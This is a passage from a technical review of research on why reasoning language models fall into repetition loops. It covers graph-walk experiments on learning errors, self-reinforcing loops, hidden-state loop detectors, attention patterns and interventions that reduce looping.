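| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Loops became rarer as the temperature rose and largely disappeared at the higher settings. Harder problems usually produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to hard problems and 13% of those to easy ones. The Phi-4 models were an exception because they often solved a problem and then repeated a statement that they would now give the answer.

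The OpenThinker3 models learned from chains of thought written by QwQ-32B, but they loop far more often than QwQ-32B does. If they had learned its behaviour perfectly, they would loop as rarely as it does, so the researchers conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts loops of decisions, in which a model repeatedly resumes from a step it has already rejected. With greedy decoding, 83% of the DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 1.5B model's failed answers to AIME problems contained such loops, compared with 48% with top-p sampling. For the 7B model, the shares were 52% and 38%. These figures cover only failed answers, so they aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that sampling reduces repeated decisions less than it reduces repeated wording.

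### When going back is the easy choice

To study how learning errors cause loops, Pipis and colleagues trained small transformers to find their way through a graph. A start node leads to a junction where five paths branch off, one of which ends at the goal. The model reads a list of all the links and then writes a walk. At every node, the walks in the training data move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3.

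Most forward steps are easy because only one link leads onwards. The model can look up the current node in the list and copy the node that follows it, which is close to what an induction head does. At the junction, this lookup returns five candidates, and transformers trained this way struggle to learn which one leads to the goal.

Suppose a model can't distinguish $n$ forward steps at all, and the training walks go back with probability $p$. To minimise its loss, it should give

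$$q_{\text{back}} = p, \qquad q_{\text{each path}} = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, going back has a probability of 0.30 and each path has 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore goes back, returns to the junction and repeats the same choice. At the same $p$, three paths are enough to cause a loop. A perfect learner would give the correct path 0.7, so greedy decoding would never go back.

The trained transformer, which had about 85 million parameters, behaved much as this calculation predicts. It often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and only 5.5% of its greedy walks reached the goal, compared with 20% when choosing a path at random. When the paths were shorter, the model learned to pick the right one and rarely looped.

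Raising the temperature reduced the looping but did not correct the probabilities. When the training walks also explored wrong paths, the model's walks at temperature 1 averaged 67 tokens, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

This loop doesn't seem to depend on copying. If the model were copying its earlier jumps back to the start, each jump should have made the next more likely. Instead, that probability stayed roughly constant in the version with exploration and generally drifted downwards in the version without it. The model kept going back because it reached the same choice each time and gave the options about the same probabilities.

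### When a small preference persists

Loops also appeared in a version of the task with no hard choice. Each training walk took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end and returned to the start if it was wrong. The best prediction at the junction is therefore a probability of 0.2 for each path. The trained model came close, but it gave some paths slightly higher probabilities and tended to do so for the same paths on later visits. With greedy decoding, it took its most-visited path about 12 times on average and reached the goal in only 44% of walks. At every positive temperature tested, about 99% of walks succeeded.

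Two results suggest that this loop reflects a lasting preference that doesn't come from copying the latest choice. The probability of the most-visited path stayed near 0.21 however often the model had tried it, whereas copying could cause the loop by making a path more likely each time the model took it. The model's second choice also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although the model had not just taken that path.

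The researchers stopped these loops by changing the training walks. They made each path that a walk had already tried 0.1 less probable and divided that probability among the untried paths. A model trained on these walks never tried the same path twice under greedy decoding. So a transformer can learn to use its history to avoid repeating a decision if repeats are made less likely in its training data.

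### How loops become entrenched

In both of the OpenThinker3 answers that Pipis and colleagues plotted, the model's confidence rose towards certainty after the final loop began. The graph models did not show this self-reinforcement until the researchers added a few looping examples to the training data. In the task with the hard choice, the researchers made 0.1% of the training walks bounce forever between the start and the junction. The probability of going back then climbed towards 1 as a loop continued.

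An ideal predictor would do the same, because repeats are evidence that the text is a repetitive one. In an ordinary walk, moving from the start to the junction has probability 0.7 and going back has probability 0.3, so a full cycle has probability 0.21. In one of the added walks, it is certain. After $k$ full cycles and a return to the junction, the odds that this is one of the added walks are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999}\cdot\frac{1}{0.7\cdot 0.21^{k}}.$$

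The ideal probability of going back is therefore about 30% on the first visit, 39% after three cycles and 96% after six.

The task without a hard choice needed more looping examples. With 1% looping examples, the average probability of the most-visited path rose from 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth.

Induction heads may carry out this update, but the model could also do it by counting how often it has gone back. Pipis and colleagues did not look for induction heads or disable any, but the comparison shows that the same architecture can loop with or without self-reinforcement, depending on a tiny part of its training data.

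### Repeated ideas before repeated words

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied how loops begin in full-size models. They wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as calculating roots to hundreds of decimal places, solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and working out who is lying in a circle of people. They distinguished numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

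At a temperature of 0.6, statement loops appeared in 4% to 45% of the open reasoning models' answers, but in less than 3% of answers from models without reasoning training. Numerical loops were common in both groups, but some may be correct answers. For example, one problem is to give the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a correct answer has 700 zeros after the decimal point, and more than 500 tokens of repeated digits count as a loop in the study.

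To see what happens before a statement loop, the researchers represented each sentence by the average of the model's final-layer vectors and grouped the sentences into 200 clusters. In the cases they show, the model began cycling through the same clusters while its wording still varied, and exact repetition followed. Many of the recurring sentences expressed doubt or a fresh start, such as "Wait, let me think differently."

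They also built a detector that monitors these vectors. Across eight models, it gave a warning before 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the text began to repeat. It also raised a false alarm on 24% to 34% of answers that never looped, so the warning signs do not always lead to a loop.

Duan and colleagues argue that the model reaches an impasse and that words like "But" and "Wait" then attract too much attention, which triggers the loop. The evidence is better for the impasse than for this trigger. Such words were unusually frequent just before repetition began, so they would receive more attention in total even if attention played no part in starting the loop. The researchers did not test whether reducing that attention prevents loops.

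### Attention to recent text

Once a loop is under way, attention concentrates on the first few tokens, which act as attention sinks, and on the most recent ones. Duan and colleagues call this a V-shaped pattern. As the loop continues, the most recent tokens receive a larger share of attention and more of them are repeats. The researchers argue that this makes the next repeat more likely.

This pattern is compatible with induction but doesn't show that induction is occurring. Duan and colleagues mention induction heads as an explanation from earlier work, but they don't identify or disable any. They count the last 128 tokens as recent text. If a cycle is 40 tokens long, an induction head would attend to a token within that window, but so would a head that always attends to the previous token. In a cycle longer than 128 tokens, the latest match would lie outside the window, and induction would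 draw attention away from recent text.

Changing what a model can attend to is a more direct test. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this for long structured tasks, though not specifically with reasoning models. It found that some heads locked onto a short stretch of repeated text. When the method detected a loop, it deleted the repeats from the model's stored keys and values, so no head could read them. This reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points. The method also discarded much of the older context, so removing the repeats may not account for the whole effect. The result still suggests that these loops persist because the model can read its earlier repeats, which copying requires.

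A milder intervention on reasoning models had a smaller effect. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted the balance of attention between the prompt and the generated text in selected layers, and reduced attention to generated words that received an unusually large share of it. Across five models, the average loop rate fell from 37% to 27%. The researchers had deliberately provoked most of the loops. The method also changes whole layers, so it can't show which heads matter.

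### Failures that outlast the repetition

Lazaridis and colleagues came closer to testing individual components in reasoning loops in their Gemma 4 experiments, although they edited neurons and larger blocks rather than attention heads. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in five of eight attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with its reasoning mode on, and in none with it off.

The edits reduced exact repetition, but when allowed to generate 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often kept correcting themselves about a fact they couldn't recall, such as an episode title. Some eventually repeated a short correction word for word, while others kept rephrasing it until they reached the limit. The researchers tried to disable components linked to self-correction in the 26-billion-parameter model. This removed the late exact loops but caused failures on prompts that had worked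 before, perhaps because the model uses the same components to check its work.

Lazaridis and colleagues also tested a training method that finds the token where one of the model's own loops began, then trains the model to prefer other tokens it had already ranked as plausible there. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-focused models, describes using this method as a regular stage of training.

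Qwen3.5-4B originally repeated text in 181 of 400 answers. After this training, it repeated text in none, but 113 of those 181 answers still ran to the token limit. Editing 100 neurons instead removed the repetition from 111 of the 181 answers, and 54 of those still reached the limit. Some of these answers may have needed more tokens, but repetition was clearly not the only thing keeping the models from finishing.

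### Where copying fits

Pipis and colleagues ran a small test that helps to separate the two kinds of loop. They cut off OpenThinker3's solution to the problem about 22 at two points and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from each with greedy decoding. When the cut was at the first contradiction, all five continuations found the mistake and reached the correct answer. When it was later, where OpenThinker3 was already repeating its sums, all five fell into the same loop.

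QwQ-32B made none of the choices that led to that loop, so the text itself must have caused it to repeat. Copying would explain this well. But the longer text also contained many confused attempts at the problem, which could have misled the teacher in other ways, and the evidence comes from only one solution. Replacing the repeated sums with paraphrases before the teacher continued would show how much the exact wording mattered.

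Copying therefore plausibly explains why reasoning models keep repeating the same wording, although researchers still need to test whether induction heads do the copying. It explains less well why a model returns to the same step in new words. The graph models returned to earlier steps because of learned preferences, even when earlier repeats did not make the next one more likely. In large models, however, heads that copy meaning rather than exact tokens could also help bring back an earlier idea.
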